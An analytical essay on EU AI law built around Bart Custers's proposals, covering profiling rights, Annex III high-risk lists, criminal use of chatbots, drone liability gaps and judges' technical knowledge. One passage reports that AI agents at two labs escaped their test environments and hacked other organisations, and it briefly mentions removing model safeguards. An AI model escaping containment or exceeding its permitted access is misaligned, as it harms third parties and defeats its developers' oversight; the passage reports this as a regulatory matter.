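In *New digital rights*, Custers (2022) asks which rights a legislature would adopt if it could start afresh. He collects proposals ranging from a right to be offline to a right to know the value of one's data. He stresses that he wants to start a broader debate and does not advocate codifying each of them. Four of the proposals concern profiling.

The AI Act does not give people a right not to know predictions about themselves. Someone who applies for life insurance may learn an estimate of their life expectancy, or of their risk of an incurable disease, without wanting to. The Act's notices and explanations serve people who want more information, and Custers accepts that a right not to know is hard to combine with decisions based on the prediction the person wants to avoid.

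He also suggests a right to a clean digital slate, because profiles can reinforce themselves and follow people for life. His examples include youthful excess and an illness that someone has overcome. The Act addresses parts of this problem. Article 15 requires providers to limit feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn, so that biased results are not reused as input. The ban on social scoring covers some cases in which behaviour in one setting leads to bad treatment in an unrelated one. Neither provision lets a person demand a fresh start. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit comes closer for cancer survivors. Insurers may not use a past diagnosis for insurance linked to a loan once a set period has passed, at most 15 years after treatment ended.

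Custers would also consider giving data an expiry date, since an address from 1985 is probably out of date. He suggests that consent could expire too, after three or five years. Article 10 of the Act requires training data for high-risk systems to be as free of errors as possible, but it sets no expiry date. He also proposes a right to change one's mind for people whose past clicks determine what they see online. The nearest equivalent is in the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to offer recommendations that are not based on profiling.

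Where the AI Act addresses these problems, it mostly does so through duties on providers. A provider must therefore examine a training set for bias even if the parent does not know it is biased. But a parent whose data are still wrong has to rely on the GDPR.

### The dispute over fixed lists

The Act treats home insurance and childcare benefits differently because of what is listed in Annex III. The list helps companies, which can find out before building a system whether the strict rules apply, and supervisors, which do not first have to prove that the system is dangerous. According to the software company Modulos, the Commission's draft guidelines describe the annex as "an exhaustive list" intended to avoid "unnecessary regulatory burdens" for most systems in the areas it covers.

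Critics doubt that the list of high-risk uses reflects risk. When the Commission proposed the Act, it acknowledged having little robust evidence of the harm AI had caused, and it relied heavily on public consultations. Parliament and the member states then added and removed uses in negotiations, often with little explanation. As a result, the Act treats a cautious life insurance model as high-risk but not a home insurance model that makes cover unaffordable for whole streets. The critics would look more closely at individual systems and weigh their benefits against their risks.

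Another objection is to the idea of risk itself, because risk analysis is used to assess harm across a population, while fundamental rights belong to each person. A fraud model that is right about 99 families in 100 may look acceptable on average and still discriminate against the remaining one.

A serious drawback of individual assessment, however, is that the provider would usually have to make the first judgement because it knows the system best, yet it has an interest in finding the risk low. In the childcare case, the authority using the model failed for years to see, or to act on, the harm the model was doing to families. A fixed list at least removes the provider's discretion for the uses it covers, and the profiling rule in Article 6(3) blocks the most obvious way around the list.

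Revising the list of high-risk uses is the better way to close gaps. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use within one of the existing areas if its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Home insurance could qualify as an essential private service. The Commission would have to consider how much people depend on the outcome, what remedies they already have, and what benefits the system brings. An insurer could reply that customers are free to go elsewhere, but this is a good answer only if its competitors do not use the same data.

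In an undated interview, Custers appeared to favour both more protection and less restriction. He said that the rules need constant adjustment so that people "don't get crushed in the wheels of technology", but he also attributed Europe's lack of technology companies like those in Silicon Valley or China to its stricter privacy rules. The EU may want to avoid scandals like the one involving Facebook and Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of users, but in his view it is now missing opportunities. He called for "a good middle way".

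Custers gave no evidence that privacy law was the cause, and Europe's fragmented markets and smaller supply of venture capital are at least as plausible as explanations. He wants engineers, ethicists and lawyers to work together from the start, so that they can build in safeguards before problems arise. At eLaw, they do this with doctors who analyse patient data, and he says people often discover that more is possible than they thought.

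## Criminal use of chatbots, drone accidents and the limits of enforcement

In a 2023 interview with Trouw about the proposed AI Act, Custers raised the problem of enforcing such rules against criminals. A supervisor can find an insurer or a benefits agency and demand its documents because it uses its software under its own name, whereas a criminal who asks a chatbot for a phishing email does not register anything or assess any risks.

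### Criminals who use chatbots

The interview covered malware, phishing and fake news. ChatGPT could write code in several programming languages, so people without technical skills could obtain harmful software from it. That software still contained errors, but according to Leiden University's summary this would not last long. Euro Security's *The criminal use of ChatGPT* reprints a warning by Europol, the EU's police agency, about the same three abuses. Custers thought cybercrime law could deal with the malware. For fake news, the summary points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

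Criminal law and the Digital Services Act both help, within limits. Suppose a man who cannot program asks a chatbot for software that locks a dentist's patient files, and then demands a ransom. Computer intrusion and extortion are crimes whichever tool he uses. But the police have to find him, possibly outside the EU, and by then the dentist has lost the files. EU law also punishes people who supply hacking tools, but only if they intend the tools to be used for a crime, which a chatbot company normally does not. The Digital Services Act makes very large platforms assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, but it does not make false news illegal or cover phishing messages sent by ordinary email.

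Dommering (2023), writing in the Dutch journal *Computerrecht*, reached much the same view of the proposed Act in other fields, including copyright, privacy and competition. He found that it only very partially addressed the problems of AI, so protection would have to come from the law of each field.

The final Act does more about criminal misuse than Custers expected, because it puts duties on the company that provides the model. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, which according to the preamble include help with cyberattacks. It must also test the model, partly by trying to provoke harmful output, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. In the dentist's case, the provider should have checked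 before release whether the model would write such software, and built in safeguards if it would.

The man can still turn to a smaller model below the threshold, or download a model and remove its safeguards, and the provider cannot then see what he does with it. Phishing is even harder to stop at the source, since a fraudulent bank email reads much like a real one. Custers's remark therefore holds up well for everyday fraud, but less well for advanced malware, where the strongest models matter most and their providers now have legal duties.

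### The Commission's first requests

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative until then.

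The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described the questions to Euractiv, whose article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The last question comes closest to Custers's concern, because a company that monitors use may notice a customer building malware. A company that ignores a request receives another and then risks a fine. The Commission can also evaluate models itself, demand specific measures and, as a last resort, fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual turnover. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern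 mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The first big test of these powers involves AI agents rather than a human criminal. In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Office asked both companies for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

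It is uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If no one outside the company can use the model yet, the exclusion seems to apply, and the companies have the better argument. Their argument is weaker if the escaped model was already on the market.

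Cybercrime law, Custers's alternative, is also hard to apply to such cases. Computer intrusion is normally a crime only if someone intends it, and an agent's developers may not have intended the attack. The victim can still claim damages, but must show who is responsible for what the software did on its own.

### The drone and the bystander

Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, illustrate that problem with a self-learning drone that swerves to avoid colliding with a passenger aircraft, crashes and injures someone on the ground. The operator could not influence the manoeuvre, and the manufacturer can say that the drone did exactly what it should, because a collision would have been far worse. The injured person may therefore receive no compensation.

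A liability gap, in their sense, exists when the law's allocation of liability does not match moral responsibility. Harm without compensation is not enough. If lightning strikes someone, no one is liable, and most people accept that. The drone is different because people chose to build and fly it. The mismatch can happen in four ways.

| Liability gap | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No one is liable | The drone decides by itself and injures a bystander | Shared responsibility, fiduciary duties |
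| The wrong person is liable | The nearest operator takes the blame for the system's decision | Fiduciary duties |
| Several parties are liable but blame each other | A weapons maker points to the army, and the army points to the maker | Shared responsibility |
| Several legal regimes compete | A developer obeys its own country's law, and victims elsewhere cannot sue it | Shared responsibility |

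The argument for shared responsibility starts from how companies make AI. Lawyers tend to separate design, deployment and use, but developers keep updating AI systems after release, and users help to train them. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, was producing racist output within 16 hours because of what users fed it. Each party therefore has some influence, but none has full control. A party can be responsible because it was at fault, could have prevented the harm, or benefits from the technology. No one is at fault in the drone case, but the manufacturer and the operator could both have thought through emergency landings, and both benefit from the flights.

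Custers and colleagues would turn this into law by reversing the burden of proof. Everyone involved would be liable unless they could prove otherwise, and each would pay only in proportion to their control. A party may also have a limited duty, such as an engineer's duty to report a danger that only others can fix.

It is less clear what a party would have to prove. According to the paper's abstract, parties escape liability if they owed no duty of care, but the main text requires proof that they had no control whatsoever. The difference matters for someone who merely orders a parcel by drone. The customer has a little control, having started the flight, but hardly owes a duty of care to people along the route. The duty-of-care test is better, because the other would make customers defend themselves in court over accidents they could not foresee.

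Proportional liability can also leave victims without full compensation. Suppose the bystander's damage is €100,000, and a court assigns 50 per cent to the manufacturer, 30 per cent to the operator and 20 per cent to a software supplier. If the manufacturer is bankrupt, the bystander receives €50,000. Under joint and several liability, the bystander could claim the full amount from the operator, who would then have to recover the rest from the others. Custers and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem in a footnote, where they say that suing ten parties must not become much more expensive than suing one.

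For highly autonomous systems, the paper also proposes fiduciary duties, the strict duties of loyalty and care that a lawyer owes a client or a guardian owes a ward. Making parties liable when they took too little care would encourage caution, but it would not help the bystander if everyone had been careful. It is also hard to see how a manufacturer could be loyal to the operator, the aircraft's passengers and people on the ground when the drone has to choose between them. The concept comes from common law, and the paper accepts that it may not transfer well to countries such as the Netherlands.

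The paper lists other drawbacks. Companies may innovate less, or avoid learning about risks so that they can deny having had control. Parties will argue about their shares until courts have built up case law. Some behaviour of autonomous systems is so unpredictable that there may be no fair division.

### What the AI Act and two directives offer the bystander

Custers and colleagues discuss the AI Act briefly but favourably. They think it moves toward their approach because it demands a high level of care, especially for riskier AI. They also explain that it focuses on market access because a developer abroad may be out of a victim's reach, but the EU can make that developer meet conditions before selling in Europe. They doubt that these conditions will keep out every problematic technology.

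The Act does less about the drone than this suggests. It leaves civil drones largely to EU aviation law, which must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, and it excludes purely military systems, which supply many of the paper's other examples. It also gives victims no right to compensation, since fines under the Act go to public funds.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier for victims to prove their claims. Custers and colleagues cite it as a sign that the EU was moving in the direction they favour, and describe it as reversing the burden of proof. Its main presumption was narrower than that, because a victim would generally still have had to show that someone was at fault before the court presumed that the fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The presumption would have been of little use in the drone case,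 where no one was at fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so.

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, is more useful. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The bystander must prove that the drone was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume one once the bystander has shown that it is likely. A breach of mandatory safety rules can also lead to this presumption, so AI Act duties may help victims indirectly.

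The manufacturer still has a defence, because the drone may not have been defective if landing there was the safest choice available. The bystander would have a better case if the drone could have landed in an empty field nearby. Where several companies are liable, the directive makes each liable for the whole amount, which protects the bystander better than the proportional shares in the paper.

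National law may already close the gap. Germany, for example, makes the keeper of an aircraft, including a drone, liable for injuries on the ground without proof of fault. This is simpler than dividing responsibility among everyone involved, and it suits an activity whose operator can buy insurance. Neither this rule nor the Product Liability Directive would help a family that loses a benefit because of a biased model. The directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss.

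### Why judges need to understand technology

Such rights offer little protection if judges cannot apply them. Custers (2024), in *A fair trial in complex technology cases*, argues that the right to a fair trial requires judges to understand the technology on which a case depends. People may not notice what a system does to them, and so never go to court. If they do, the company or authority knows far more about it than they do. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives both sides a fair chance to present their case and requires the court to examine the crucial facts itself. A judge who does not understand the system has to rely on the party that controls it, and so cannot examine those facts independently.

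Custers also concludes from a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that judges must either have the necessary expertise or exclude the evidence. That goes beyond the passage he relies on, which concerns technical evidence that a party had no real opportunity to comment on. The judgment does not require judges to be experts when both sides can properly challenge the evidence.

He illustrates his argument with three Dutch cases. In the first, former Uber drivers wanted to see their data and find out whether Uber profiled them. In 2021, the Amsterdam district court accepted without further questions that a system called Driver's Profiles contained no profiles. It also accepted that the processing had no significant effect on drivers, although the processing seems to have influenced which rides they got and therefore how much they earned. The court of appeal overturned most of this in April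 2023. Because Uber held most of the relevant information, it had to give detailed reasons if it refused to share any.

The second case began when the city of Eindhoven used risk profiles to select "wonderment addresses" for fraud checks, including home visits. The city could not adequately explain how it had selected them. The Netherlands' highest court for social security cases therefore could not rule out discrimination, and found that the city had obtained its evidence unlawfully. Custers approves of the court's caution but does not think it guarantees a fair trial, because a judge who does not understand a lawful method might reject it for that reason alone.

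Custers prefers the way the Council of State, the highest general administrative court, handled AERIUS, a computer model that calculates how much nitrogen from farms, traffic and industry ends up in nature reserves. The judges examined its data and assumptions in detail and ruled that authorities must publish such choices fully, in time and on their own initiative. In 2019 they rejected the government's nitrogen programme as a basis for permits, which halted many building projects. Custers acknowledges that such scrutiny takes time and highly skilled judges. His argument concerns complex technology in general, and AERIUS may not be AI under the Act.

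The cases only partly support his conclusion. The Amsterdam court of appeal and the social security court protected people mainly by making the party with the information explain itself, which takes persistence more than technical training. Judges still need some knowledge to recognise a bad explanation. *Technologiekennis voor een eerlijk proces*, the Dutch version of the paper, adds the childcare benefits scandal, in which judges saw only the cases that a discriminatory algorithm had selected. A judge could have examined each file conscientiously and still missed the discrimination, because finding it required asking how the files had reached the court.

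### Experts, specialised courts and unequal tools

Custers supports letting courts appoint experts, as they do for DNA or psychiatry, and notes that 22 EU countries keep official registers of court experts. But a judge must first recognise that a case needs an expert, much as a family doctor must know when to refer a patient. The judge must then be able to assess the expert's report, because if judges always follow an expert blindly, the expert is in effect deciding the case. The argument is convincing, but it shows only that judges need basic knowledge.

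Custers points out that even lawyers with extra training fall for the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence with the chance that a matching person is innocent. If one person in a million has a certain DNA profile, about 18 people in a country of 18 million have it, so a match alone does not prove guilt. He therefore also suggests adding technical experts to the bench, with lawyers in the majority, or sending complex cases to specialised courts, as the Netherlands does with shipping cases in Rotterdam. Specialised courts cost money to set up, and critics fear that interest groups can influence them more easily.

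AI may also help judges. In 2024 a Dutch judge used ChatGPT in a ruling, which caused a public outcry. Leiden University's *Bart Custers writes blog post on judge who used ChatGPT* (2024) reports that Custers saw no cause for panic, provided there were clear ground rules. Based on his fair-trial argument, one such rule could be that a judge who takes a fact from a chatbot should let both parties respond to it before ruling.

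In 2025, Custers raised a concern about lawyers' use of expensive research tools. Large firms can search thousands of cases for what they need, and Leiden University reports him as saying that this takes expertise as well as money. The AI Act does little about this unequal access. Annex III covers AI meant to help judicial authorities research and apply the law, but not similar tools used by law firms. Even strict rules for both would make the tools safer, but not affordable for a tenant suing a housing company. Legal aid or public access to good research tools would do more.

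### Who checks the providers

Custers expects supervisory authorities to resolve more technical disputes without a court case, and mentions the specialised authorities that the AI Act requires. Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung are more sceptical, arguing in *The European Union's AI Act* (2025) that the Act leaves critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or ways for people to seek redress. For most Annex III systems, the provider checks compliance itself, and no outside body has to approve the system before sale.

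Their criticism adds to Custers's concern about courts. A judge in a dispute over a high-risk system may receive a long technical file, but the provider wrote it and chose the tests. The file is still valuable. Eindhoven could not even explain its method, and a provider that must record its choices in advance will find it harder to invent reasons later. But someone with technical knowledge has to read the file critically.

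In the Netherlands, the data protection authority and the national inspectorate for digital infrastructure advised the government in November 2024 on how to divide supervision under the AI Act. The data protection authority would supervise most Annex III uses, while financial supervisors such as the AFM would cover their own sector. The Netherlands then missed the August 2025 deadline for designating its authorities. The bans on crime prediction and face scraping already applied by then, but an authority cannot impose fines under the Act until national law gives it that power. Until then, people harmed by a banned system have to rely on the GDPR or go to court themselves.
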